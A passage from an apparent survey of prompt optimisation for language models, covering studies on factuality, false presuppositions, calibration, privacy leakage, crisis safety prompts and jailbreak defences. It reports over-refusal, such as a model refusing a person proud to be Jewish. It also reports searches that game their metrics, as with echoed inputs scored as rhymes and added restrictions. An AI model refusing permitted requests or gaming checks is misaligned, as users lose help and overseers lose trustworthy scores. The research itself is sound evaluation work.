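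But right answers fell from 86.9% to about 78.7% of all questions. The prompts removed 8.2 percentage points of right answers and 4.2 points of wrong ones, so they are worth using only if k is above about 2. Şenol classes 69% of the abstentions as lost value. The confidence ratings were somewhat informative, since the models would have been wrong on roughly a third of the questions they declined, compared with 13% overall. A report should therefore give both coverage (the share of questions answered) and accuracy on the answered questions. In the example above, A has 100% coverage and 70% accuracy, and B has 75% coverage and 87% accuracy.

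### Questions that assume something false

Some questions have no straightforward true answer because they assume something false, such as "In what year did Anne Frank give birth to Goethe?" A good assistant corrects the assumption, but it should also answer ordinary questions without inventing objections to them.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (August 2026) used GEPA to improve a plain question-answering prompt in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They ran one search using only questions with false presuppositions and another that also used ordinary questions. Each search was limited to 500 calls. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 0 to 5, with top marks requiring a clear and accurate correction if the question had a false presupposition, or a direct answer without unnecessary scepticism if it was an ordinary question.

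The largest effects came on Cancer-Myth, a set of questions based on myths about cancer, with Gemini 3 Flash as the target model and no outside sources. There were 100 test questions of each kind. The first two columns of results show how often the answers got top marks:

| Prompt | False presupposition | Ordinary question | Weighted score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
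| GEPA, false presuppositions only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| GEPA, both kinds | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |

With the prompt tuned only on questions containing false presuppositions, the model wrongly challenged three-quarters of the ordinary questions. Tests on false-presupposition questions alone would have shown a 68-point gain and missed these errors.

The weighted score in the last column estimates how the prompts would perform in real use. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% contained a false presupposition, so the score applies that share to the average marks for each kind of question. Based on the same marks, the one-sided prompt would beat the plain prompt only if at least 47% of questions contained a false presupposition.

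Wang and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt is the best choice overall. But on Cancer-Myth, the balanced prompt, which was tuned on both kinds of question, matches it, and outperforms it once more than about 12% of questions contain false presuppositions. The estimated share is 13%, but this comes from 100 questions and is too rough to settle which prompt is better. Wang and colleagues also note that people may make more false assumptions when they ask about medicine, which would favour the balanced prompt.

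The trade-off was milder on other question sets. On CREPE, which draws its questions from a Reddit forum, the one-sided prompt raised the share of answers earning top marks from 70% to 81% on questions with false presuppositions, but lowered it from 100% to 78% on ordinary questions. The balanced prompt also reached 81%, and fell only to 86% on ordinary questions. On (QA)², which consists of real search queries, Gemini already did well and GEPA made little difference unless web search was available. On Cancer-Myth, the smaller Gemma 4 E4B showed the same pattern as Gemini, with top marks rising from 3% to 62% on questions with false presuppositions and falling from 100% to 64% on ordinary ones.

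Gemini 3 Flash wrote the prompts and graded all the answers, including its own, which is one reason for caution. Three human annotators graded a sample of answers from the other three benchmarks, but not from the cancer questions, which need medical expertise. Their grades supported using Gemini 3 Flash as a judge.

### Small models that optimise for themselves

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, report that prompt optimisation made small models less factual. They ran three optimisers, EvoPrompt, OPRO and PromptWizard, on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model served as its own optimiser, as it would have to on a phone without a connection to a larger model. GPT-5 then judged whether the answers contained hallucinations, meaning claims that the evidence doesn't support. The table gives the average share of answers without hallucinations over three datasets, with 500 questions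 from each:

| Prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.6% | 50.9% |
| OPRO | 42.7% | 49.8% |
| PromptWizard | 41.3% | 48.1% |

All 18 scores fell, by between 0.2 and 6.0 points. The smallest drops could each be due to chance, because a score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. The consistent direction is better evidence of a real decline, although the 18 comparisons are not independent because they share the same two models and three datasets.

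The losses may reflect the set-up more than factual knowledge. PromptWizard also cut the 3B model's score on a set of reasoning tasks from 42.2% to 10.4%, a drop so large that the prompts probably disrupted the form or length of the answers. Shim and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, and the optimised prompts added about 2,800 to 4,200 tokens to the input. They also wanted to show the advantages of their own method, which makes small edits to each question. Still, the results are consistent with OPRO's earlier failures on Llama 2.

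A search can also fail to find a better prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes using GEPA to try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Qwen3 8B. The metric checked whether the model's approval or disapproval of a user's action matched a human respondent's. After about 8,000 scored calls, with GPT-5 mini as the optimiser model, GEPA had not improved on the original prompt. This may be because no short set of rules predicts which actions a particular person will approve of.

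### Checking citations and stating confidence

Optimisation has been more useful for checking claims that someone else has made. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, GEPA improved the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. The metric was balanced accuracy,

(detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

which is 50% for a model that flags every citation and also for one that flags none. This prevents the kind of one-sided success that Wang and colleagues found on Cancer-Myth. The optimised prompt did better on test entries that the optimiser had never used, but it did not bring Haiku level with frontier models running the default prompt. An answer of "uncertain" scored 0, the same as a mistake, so the search had no reason to favour prompts that encouraged the model to admit doubt.

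A model can also be more honest about doubt by stating how confident it is. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, asked GPT-4.1 for a confidence with each answer and measured it with the Brier score,

(1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. They gave information about confidence to GEPA and to their own optimiser, RPT, which reads a report on the errors across the whole training set before each edit. With four different optimiser models and three tasks, GEPA lowered the Brier score in 11 of 12 cases and left it unchanged in the other.

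Much of that improvement, however, came from more accurate answers rather than better confidence estimates. If a model's stated confidence is always 100%, its Brier score equals its error rate. On HotpotQA, with GPT-5 as the optimiser model, GPT-4.1's error rate fell from 42.4% to 33.2% and its Brier score from 0.410 to 0.296. With confidence fixed at 100%, the fall in errors alone would have lowered the Brier score by 0.092, compared with the actual fall of 0.114. Even after optimisation, a constant confidence of 66.8%, equal to the model's accuracy, would have given a better Brier score (0.668 × 0.332 = 0.222) than its stated confidence did.

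RPT did better, with 68.4% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.241. About a third of its improvement came from more realistic confidence, but it too would have scored better by stating one constant confidence figure for every answer. On a task involving financial or other specialist formulas, its final Brier score of 0.129 was slightly better than a constant figure would have achieved.

### What a prompt can and cannot change

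These results suggest that a prompt can affect whether a model guesses at a factual answer, whether it checks the question and its own reasoning, and how it uses any sources it has. A prompt can't make the model recall a fact it never learned. If neither the leaflet nor the model's training data contains the price of a locker, general advice in the prompt won't produce the right price, though it can stop the model from making one up.

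The false-presupposition study fits this account well. Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to check individual statements without sources. On Cancer-Myth, it rejected 93% of the false statements but accepted only 33% of the true ones. If a model this poor at telling the two apart becomes more suspicious, it will correct more false assumptions but also reject more true ones. GEPA's one-sided prompt had that effect. When Gemini could search the web, the same method scored 91% on false presuppositions and 62% on ordinary questions, compared with 97% and 21% without it. Web search made the trade-off much less severe, although it did not help when the model checked the cancer statements one at a time.

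GEPA's large gains on HotpotQA fit the account too. The facts came from Wikipedia articles, and the prompt helped the model find them.

APE's result is harder to explain by caution alone, because abstaining can raise truthfulness but not the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. InstructGPT had probably learned both the misconception and the truth for some questions, and a better prompt made it more likely to give the truth. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, and a developer can't tell in advance whether fixing it requires a better prompt or a better source of information.

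Accuracy may also improve without any change in truthfulness. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA's edits raised the MATH-500 test score from 85.2% to 90.8%. Many of these edits concerned the form of the answer, and some of the answers newly marked correct had been near-misses.

A prompt can add knowledge only if its text contains that knowledge. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes GEPA prompts for algebra that recommended Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factorised, and prompts that explained how to handle false statements instead of inventing proofs of them. This helps if the optimiser model can supply information that the target model lacks or doesn't use unprompted. It works best for a rule that applies to many questions, because a prompt has no room for thousands of unrelated facts and the search can't determine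 which ones future users will need.

Shim and colleagues' own method works around this by generating up to three relevant facts for each question, using a version of the small model fine-tuned on text from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Without that component, the average gain for the 3B model fell from 2.3 points to 0.5. This supports the account, because the component supplies information that a fixed instruction could not.

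Prompts may also fail to bring out information that the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models internally represent how likely they are to be right. This signal is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often they are right, but it is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the internal representations to bring the two into line reduced calibration error far more than combining answers to cautious and confident prompts. *ConfTuner* (2025) likewise describes the effect of prompting on calibration as limited, and fine-tunes the model instead. These results don't rule out a better prompt, but they suggest that prompt optimisation alone is unlikely to give developers reliable confidence figures.

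## Does prompt optimisation make answers safer?

A safer prompt should reduce harmful answers without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose the swimming pool's assistant receives 100 harmful requests, such as how to make a toxic gas from pool chemicals, and 100 harmless ones, such as how to kill algae in a hot tub. Three made-up prompts perform as follows:

| Prompt | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Score on harmful requests only | Average score on both kinds |
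|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 12 | 3 | 88% | 92.5% |
| Careful revision | 4 | 6 | 96% | 95% |
| "Refuse every request" | 0 | 100 | 100% | 50% |

If the search scores only the harmful requests, the prompt that refuses everything wins. Averaging the two scores puts it last.

An equally weighted average may still be the wrong target, because most real requests are harmless. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the careful revision prevents 8 harmful answers but refuses another 297 harmless requests. The revision is an improvement only if a harmful answer is at least 37 times as bad as a needless refusal. That seems reasonable for answers about toxic gas but not for mildly rude ones. A developer could also limit needless refusals and choose the prompt that gives the fewest harmful answers within that limit.

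### Measuring over-refusal

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 models with downloadable weights. Judge models labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, which gives two rates:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)
harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

The correlation between the two rates across models was −0.03, so knowing how often a model refuses harmless requests says almost nothing about how often it gives harmful answers. Four models show how much the combinations vary on OR-Bench, a benchmark with many harmless requests that sound risky:

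| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Airavata refuses two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gives harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5 does well on both, so a model can give few harmful answers without refusing many harmless requests.

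The over-refusal rate depends on the test questions. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and 2.80% on BOLD, which uses mostly harmless text from Wikipedia. A defensive prompt tested only on easy questions could therefore seem to cause no over-refusal. Averages can also hide higher refusal rates for particular groups. On a benchmark about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those about Jewish people. In one example, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

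Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models from different families. The judges gave similar over-refusal rates but often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so a second judge should check any measured fall in harmful answers. Small samples also leave refusal rates uncertain. If a prompt causes no refusals on 100 harmless requests, the true rate could still be about 3%.

### DRPO and its changing criteria

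Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization (DRPO) was an early attempt to make a language model a helpful and harmless assistant by searching for prompts instead of training it. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to untuned models, which have only learned to continue text, and to models that already had assistant training.

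DRPO first improves a set of 16 few-shot examples. Half show how to handle unethical requests, and the other half show how to give informative answers. GPT-4 Turbo criticises and rewrites each answer over five rounds. DRPO then uses the same improved examples for all target models.

The second stage searches for a system prompt for each target model, starting from a basic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." Each of its 20 steps works as follows:

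1. Take one question from a set of 180, which includes some harmful requests, and retrieve the two most similar examples.
2. Have the target model answer the question with the current system prompt and those two examples.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo score the answer from 1 to 5 on the criteria that matter for this question, and explain the scores.
4. Have GPT-4 Turbo write three revisions of each system prompt in the beam, and keep the best two for the next step.

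The criteria in step 3 give the method its name. GPT-4 Turbo picks between two and five of them from a list of 14, or proposes new ones. A question about today's news might call for the "limitations" criterion, which rewards the model for admitting that it has no current information, while a distressed message might call for empathy. If R_q is the set of criteria for question q, the reward for an answer σ is their average score:

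R(σ) = (1/|R_q|) · Σ r(σ), summed over the criteria r in R_q

This is a risky way to score safety. An answer that scores 1 for safety and 5 on each of four other criteria still averages 4.2, and GPT-4 Turbo might not choose safety as a criterion. Each step also tests the prompts on only one question, so which ones are kept depends largely on luck.

Singla and colleagues tested eight models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without assistant training, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A version of GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers to 800 questions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The comparison included URIAL, an expert-written prompt with three examples. The average scores for the three pairs of models, from 1 to 5, were:

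| Model | Untuned, basic prompt | Untuned, URIAL | Untuned, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

With DRPO, the untuned versions of Mistral and Llama 2 scored higher than the tuned versions did with a basic prompt. Untuned Llama 3, the newest of the three, did not. DRPO also beat URIAL in every row of the results table, but the published URIAL scores for untuned Llama 3 match those for tuned Mistral on all five criteria, which looks like a copying error.

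The examples contributed more than the system prompt. Replacing the optimised system prompt with a basic one lowered untuned Llama 2's score from 4.23 to 4.17, while removing the examples lowered it to 3.63. Varying the criteria by question also helped. Tuned Mistral scored 4.06 with varied criteria and 3.86 when the search used the same six for every question.

We can learn little about safety from these results. Another 200 questions in the benchmark test safety, but Singla and colleagues did not report those scores because every method was already close to the maximum. The high scores are mildly encouraging because they suggest that a prompt alone can make an untuned model decline straightforward harmful requests. But they can't establish that DRPO is safer than URIAL or ordinary training, and they don't measure over-refusal.

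The gains also depend on scores from one model family. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts and scored them during the search, and another version of it did the final grading using overlapping criteria. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, depth and engagement accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over the basic prompt, while factuality rose only from 4.41 to 4.53. The optimised prompt for that model includes instructions to use storytelling and emotional resonance. Singla and colleagues read the final prompts and found no severe problems, but they acknowledge that the automatic scores could reward undesirable behaviour.

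### Keeping private data from an outside model

Later studies have results that are easier to interpret because they measure narrower kinds of harm, such as leaking private data to a company's model. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a trusted model on the user's own computer writes a request without the private details and sends it to a stronger outside model. The trusted model then uses the reply to answer the original question. Their benchmark, PUPA, contains 901 real exchanges with ChatGPT or GPT-4, with about three pieces of private information in each.

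They optimised the system's prompts with MIPROv2 to maximise

(quality − leakage + form) / 2

Quality is 1 if a judge model rates the final answer at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 answer, and 0 otherwise. Leakage is the share of private items that appear in the request sent to the outside model. Form is 1 if that request is a proper prompt and 0 if it contains, for instance, a preamble. A system that sends nothing useful to the outside model leaks nothing but will probably score poorly on quality, so this metric penalises excessive caution. With Llama 3.1 8B as the trusted model, the optimised system matched the original quality on 85.5% of requests and leaked 7.5% of the private items.

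Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA on the same task, with a score that combines response quality and leakage. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 78.57 to 94.47 on 221 test requests. GEPA's feedback to the optimiser model included both parts of the score, which distinguished requests that leaked a name from those too vague to be useful. The seed prompt was a one-sentence instruction to write a privacy-preserving request. Later versions included instructions to replace names and places with general descriptions, summarise the user's documents instead of copying them, and keep enough context for a useful reply.

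The gain is large, but the combined score doesn't show how much of it comes from better privacy. If the two parts count equally, 94.47 could mean no leakage and 89% quality, or perfect quality and 11% leakage. The quality part is also fairly noisy. In a check by Li, Raghuram and colleagues, their quality judge agreed with the majority of human raters on about 34 of 50 pairs of answers.

A follow-up study left leakage out of the search. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, were concerned that people can be identifiable without being named, for example as a pregnant nurse in a particular city. They had a model estimate k, the number of people who fit the description in the outgoing request, and added this to the metric as

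log₂(k) / log₂(400 million)

where 400 million is the assumed number of English speakers. A description that fits 1,000 people scores 0.35, and one that fits 100,000 scores 0.58. The rest of the metric rewarded quality and proper form. They measured the leakage of private items only after optimisation, on PUPA requests that the search had not used:

| Trusted model | Quality before | Quality after | Leakage before | Leakage after |
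|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 48% | 44% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 67% | 29% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 83% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 46% | 55% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 65% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 80% | 35% | 67% |

Quality improved in five of the six models, but leakage rose in four. Leakage nearly doubled for Qwen2.5 7B, and quality fell. The score for k was already above 90% for most models and hardly changed, so the search was probably raising almost only quality. Including more of the user's details is one way to get a better reply from the outside model. The drop in leakage for the two smallest Llama models suggests that better requests can also be more private, but developers can't rely on this.

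### Protective prompts for people in crisis

Models sometimes give harmful answers to harmless requests. For example, when a person in distress asks for comfort, the model may agree that their situation is hopeless. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) searched for system prompts to prevent this. Because such failures are hard to produce on demand, the researchers created what they call "dark" models by altering the internal activations of three small models to strengthen traits such as downplaying distress and encouraging avoidance.

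GPT-4o then wrote ten protective prompts, using an analysis of the language in the dark models' harmful answers. An evolutionary search ran for ten generations, with five crossovers and five mutations in each. The metric was a judge model's average score for replies to single crisis messages, on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5. A reply to someone with suicidal thoughts earns a 5 only if it shows compassion, checks for immediate danger, offers suitable local help and follows up. Ignoring the person or changing the subject gets only 2, so a refusal scores badly.

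Chia and colleagues tested the winner on 60 conversations of 20 turns each, with the dark version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| System prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.43 |
| Generic safety prompt 1 | 2.62 |
| Generic safety prompt 2 | 2.66 |
| Generic safety prompt 3 | 2.38 |
| Evolved prompt | 2.88 |

The evolved prompt did best, beating the best generic prompt by 0.22 points, and it helped in long conversations although the search had used only single messages. But its score of 2.88 is below 3, the scale's "partially appropriate" level. The unaltered Llama model averages about 4.1 on the study's larger set of conversations, so the prompt closed only about a quarter of the gap.

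The result doesn't show that the prompt would help an ordinary model, which already does much better and may fail in other ways. A developer also can't learn from the average whether the prompt makes the model treat ordinary sadness as an emergency. A model did all the grading, and Chia and colleagues plan to compare its scores with human judgments.

Their study also shows a gap in the usual safety tests. On 520 plainly harmful requests, the more strongly altered Llama model gave unsafe answers to 0.2%, compared with 5.4% for the original, yet its average score in crisis conversations was 2.3. A prompt search that counted only harmful requests answered would have scored the altered model above the original.

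### Searching for defensive prompts

A developer can also search for text that helps a model refuse when someone deliberately tries to get round its safety training. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO), from Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, looks for a short suffix that the system adds after the user's message. It chooses the suffix s to minimise

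−log p(refusal | x*, s)

where x* is the disguised version of a harmful request that is most likely to succeed against the current suffix. The search alternates between finding this worst case and replacing tokens in the suffix to make a refusal more likely. Preparing for the worst case reduces the risk that the suffix will work against only one kind of disguise. The method needs gradients, so Zhou, Li and Wang ran it on Llama 2 7B and then used the same 20-token suffix on other models.

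On one benchmark, the suffix cut the success rate of the strongest type of attack on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. The search had used that type of attack, though. The table gives the results on a second benchmark, where four of the six types were new, with scores out of 10 for ordinary conversation:

| Model | Attack success without suffix | With suffix | Conversation score without suffix | With suffix |
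|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 48.0% | 29.6% | 6.57 | 5.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.7% | 3.2% | 6.18 | 6.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 18.5% | 8.32 | 7.81 |
| GPT-4 | 19.2% | 15.7% | 9.32 | 9.20 |

Vicuna, which had little safety training, improved most in percentage points, but its conversation score also fell most. GPT-4 lost little quality and gained only 3.5 points of protection. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most two percentage points. Zhou, Li and Wang report that the suffix did not cause needless refusals, although models sometimes mentioned it in their answers, mainly when the user's message was short. They suggest adding the suffix only to longer messages. A set of harmless requests that sound risky would test over-refusal more directly than conversation scores do.

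*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ordinary safety prompts can cause over-refusal because they tend to shift the model's internal representation of every request, including harmless ones, towards refusal. The models could already tell harmful and harmless requests apart without a safety prompt. Directed representation optimisation, the paper's method, therefore trains the safety prompt to move representations of harmful requests towards refusal and those of harmless requests away from it. In tests on eight models, it made human-written safety prompts more protective without reducing general performance. The optimised prompt is a soft prompt, which people can't read.

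A fixed prompt can't react to someone who keeps rewording a refused request. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) puts a small model in front of the target model to rewrite each incoming prompt. Training rewards the small model when the target model answers harmless prompts well and refuses harmful ones. Training also continues during use. When the target model refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and updates the small model to make similar refusals more likely.

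A stream of near-identical prompts could push the small model too far in one direction. The system therefore splits each update g into a part g∥ that repeats the direction of recent updates and a part g⊥ that is new, and applies

g′ = 0.01 · g∥ + g⊥

so that only 1% of the repeated part remains. It also replays earlier harmful and harmless prompts to keep the small model from forgetting them.

Without a defence, four types of attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded about 68% of the time on average. The rewriting model reduced this to 43%, and learning during use reduced it to 28%. Kaneko and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a good reference answer better. Perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o mini and also fell for the two other target models. Several competing defences raised it.

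However, perplexity doesn't measure refusals, and the system could become too cautious. If the target model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, the system labels the prompt harmful and learns to encourage similar refusals. The replayed harmless prompts should limit this. Still, perplexity was slightly worse with learning during use than without it on all three models (5.9 against 5.7 for GPT-4o mini), which is consistent with a small negative effect.

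### Prompts and safety training

Prompt search takes little compute or money. DRPO's search for a system prompt takes 380 model calls by Singla and colleagues' formula, and Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 in total running GEPA on all six of their tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini. A developer can also read a prompt like GEPA's for PUPA, delete a bad rule and test the result the same day, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Directed representation optimisation lacks this advantage, and RPO largely lacks it too, because its search does not require the suffix to make sense.

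Prompts can also compete with training on some measures. Untuned models with DRPO prompts beat two of three tuned ones on the judge's scores for helpfulness and style. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat reinforcement learning on PUPA by about five points. PUPA suits prompting because the model mostly needs to know which details to remove and how to replace them.

The case for training is stronger when the model has harmful tendencies or the user is working against the rules. A model reads its safety rules and the user's message as one text, and it prioritises the rules mostly because of its training. The best prompt for the dark Llama model left about three-quarters of the damage in place. Even with RPO's suffix, attacks on GPT-4 succeeded about one time in six.

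Al Hasan and Biswas also found that over-refusal and harmful compliance were fairly stable within model families, across generations and sizes, which they attribute to how developers train each family. With so few generations per family, the pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). But individual models differ enough to affect what a prompt can achieve. On OR-Bench, a perfect safety prompt could lower Qwen2.5 7B's harmful compliance by only 0.16 percentage points, and a poorly written one could easily raise needless refusals by more than that. A prompt could lower DeepSeek-R1 7B's harmful compliance much further, since it starts at 29.71%.

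## What happens to behaviour that the score leaves out?

A search keeps prompts that raise its metric, and any behaviour the metric doesn't measure can change without the developer noticing. For example, a search that scores only answers to harmful requests can favour a prompt that makes the model refuse every request. Some optimised prompts raise the score without getting the model to do the task at all, while others improve its performance on the task but also change behaviour that nobody was measuring.

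### Words that rhyme with themselves

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 small tasks, one of which was to write a word that rhymes with the input, such as "ring" for "sing". Of the five instructions that APE selected for this task, one asked for a rhyming word and scored 55% on the test questions. The other four told the model to return the input with a capital first letter or entirely in capitals. They scored 99% or 100% because the metric accepted any word that rhymes with the input, including the input itself.

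The optimiser model almost certainly did not exploit the metric deliberately, because in APE's default version it gets no information about the scoring. One of its wrong guesses at the instruction happened to score better than the right one, so the search selected it. The test used the same metric, so rhyming still counts among the 24 tasks on which APE matched or beat human instructions.

Zhou and colleagues discovered the exploit when they added worked examples of real rhymes to the prompts. Accuracy rose to 61% with the one instruction that asked for real rhymes, but fell to between 3% and 39% with the other four, because those instructions and the examples described different tasks. Reading the instructions would have revealed the exploit sooner. A simple fix is for the metric to reject any answer that repeats the input.

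### Stricter rules and longer prompts

A prompt can also exploit a metric while still producing roughly what the user wanted. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses the term "prompt hacking" for adding restrictions that the task doesn't require but that make an answer more likely to pass. In one example, a request for at least 50 sentences became a request for exactly 65. In others, a limit of 300 words became 200, or the prompt banned words that the user never objected to.

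In the optimiser PrefPO, a judge model compares the answers from two prompts against written criteria, and an optimiser model then rewrites the losing prompt. Its developers compared it with TextGrad on 148 requests from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-5 rewrote each one in a separate search, and GPT-4.1 then judged which prompts contained hacks.

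| Prompts | Passed all 20 runs | Flagged as hacking | Average length, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None, by design | 12.8% | 1 |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 85.8% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 37.2% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 75.7% | 31% | 2.2 |

The flag rates are only a rough guide. The judge also flagged an eighth of the original prompts, including one that asked for start-up ideas in English when the criteria didn't mention a language. No person checked the verdicts. The judge looked only for extra restrictions on an answer's form, so it would have missed a prompt that narrowed the content. Still, the gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is too large for occasional misjudgements to explain.

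"Hacking" is a harsh word for some of these edits, since a careful writer with a limit of 300 words also aims a little lower. But a firm cap of 200 removes a third of the space the user allowed, and a program that only checks for fewer than 300 words can't detect the loss. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make the answers worse. This is plausible, but they measured only the prompts and the pass rates.

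The clearest example is a short request for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, where the poem had to end with a fixed sentence. TextGrad turned the request into a prompt of 4,002 characters. The new prompt forbids apostrophes, contractions and accented letters, so the model has to write "cafe" without its accent, and it includes a long checklist that even specifies the character code of the final question mark. PrefPO's version had 350 characters and passed just as reliably, so most of TextGrad's extra text wasn't needed even for the score.

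Long prompts are also harder to check and repair. Sixteen of the company's researchers and engineers rated a sample of prompts for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.5 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.6, though agreement among the raters was low. Singhal and colleagues suspect that TextGrad's restrictions accumulate because it keeps revising a single prompt, whereas PrefPO edits only the losing prompt in each comparison.

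### Four requirements and one score

Han and Kim asked in October 2026 whether optimisation damages requirements that are in the prompt but don't count towards the score. Before the main runs, they set out their hypotheses, definitions and statistical tests in a dated record in their own code repository. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each on three tasks: HotpotQA, IFEval and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the target model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the optimiser model. The optimisers could change only the instructions and could call the target model at most 500 times per run.

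For the two question-answering tasks, the seed prompt stated these requirements, and a program checked each one:

| Requirement | What the prompt asked for | What the program checked |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A single JSON object (a structured text format) and nothing else | The whole output is valid JSON with the right fields |
| Citation (HotpotQA only) | The titles of the paragraphs that support the answer | Every title is in the input, with at least one for an answerable question |
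| Abstention | "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain the answer | The model gives that reply to unanswerable questions |
| Length | An answer of at most 20 words | The word count |

The search saw only exact match, the share of answerable questions on which the answer is the same as the reference. To measure side effects, Han and Kim compared the answers to each test question under the seed prompt and the optimised prompt:

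net regression = (new violations − repairs) / number of test questions

A new violation is an answer that met the requirement before optimisation and breaks it afterwards, and a repair is the opposite. On HotpotQA, the averages over three runs were:

| | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Net regression in citation (points) | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
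| Net regression in length (points) | | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |

Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, but valid citations, short answers and abstentions all became much rarer. The model's ordinary variation can't explain these declines, since running the seed prompt twice produced new violations on at most 0.7% of questions. The results met the criterion the study had fixed in advance for confirming that all three optimisers break requirements they are not scored on.

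However, the harm was mostly limited to HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, and abstention improved by a few points. On IFEval, the seed prompt already scored 90.8%, and the optimisers hardly changed anything.

### Answers that stopped at 200 tokens

Han and Kim then noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a single cause. The optimised prompts led the model to reason in ordinary text before it wrote the JSON object. The study limited outputs to 200 tokens, so the model often ran out of space before it reached the object. This happened on 27.5% of HotpotQA questions with GEPA's prompts, 47.0% with MIPROv2's and 13.9% with TextGrad's, compared with 0.7% for the seed prompt.

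The study counted an output without a readable object as breaking every content requirement that applied to the question. One unfinished answer could count as a bad citation, a failure to abstain and an overlong answer. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were outputs of this kind. All 1,629 unreadable outputs on the two question-answering tasks were exactly 200 tokens long.

As a check, Han and Kim ran the same HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and every output contained a readable object:

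| | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net regression in citation (points) | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression in length (points) | | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
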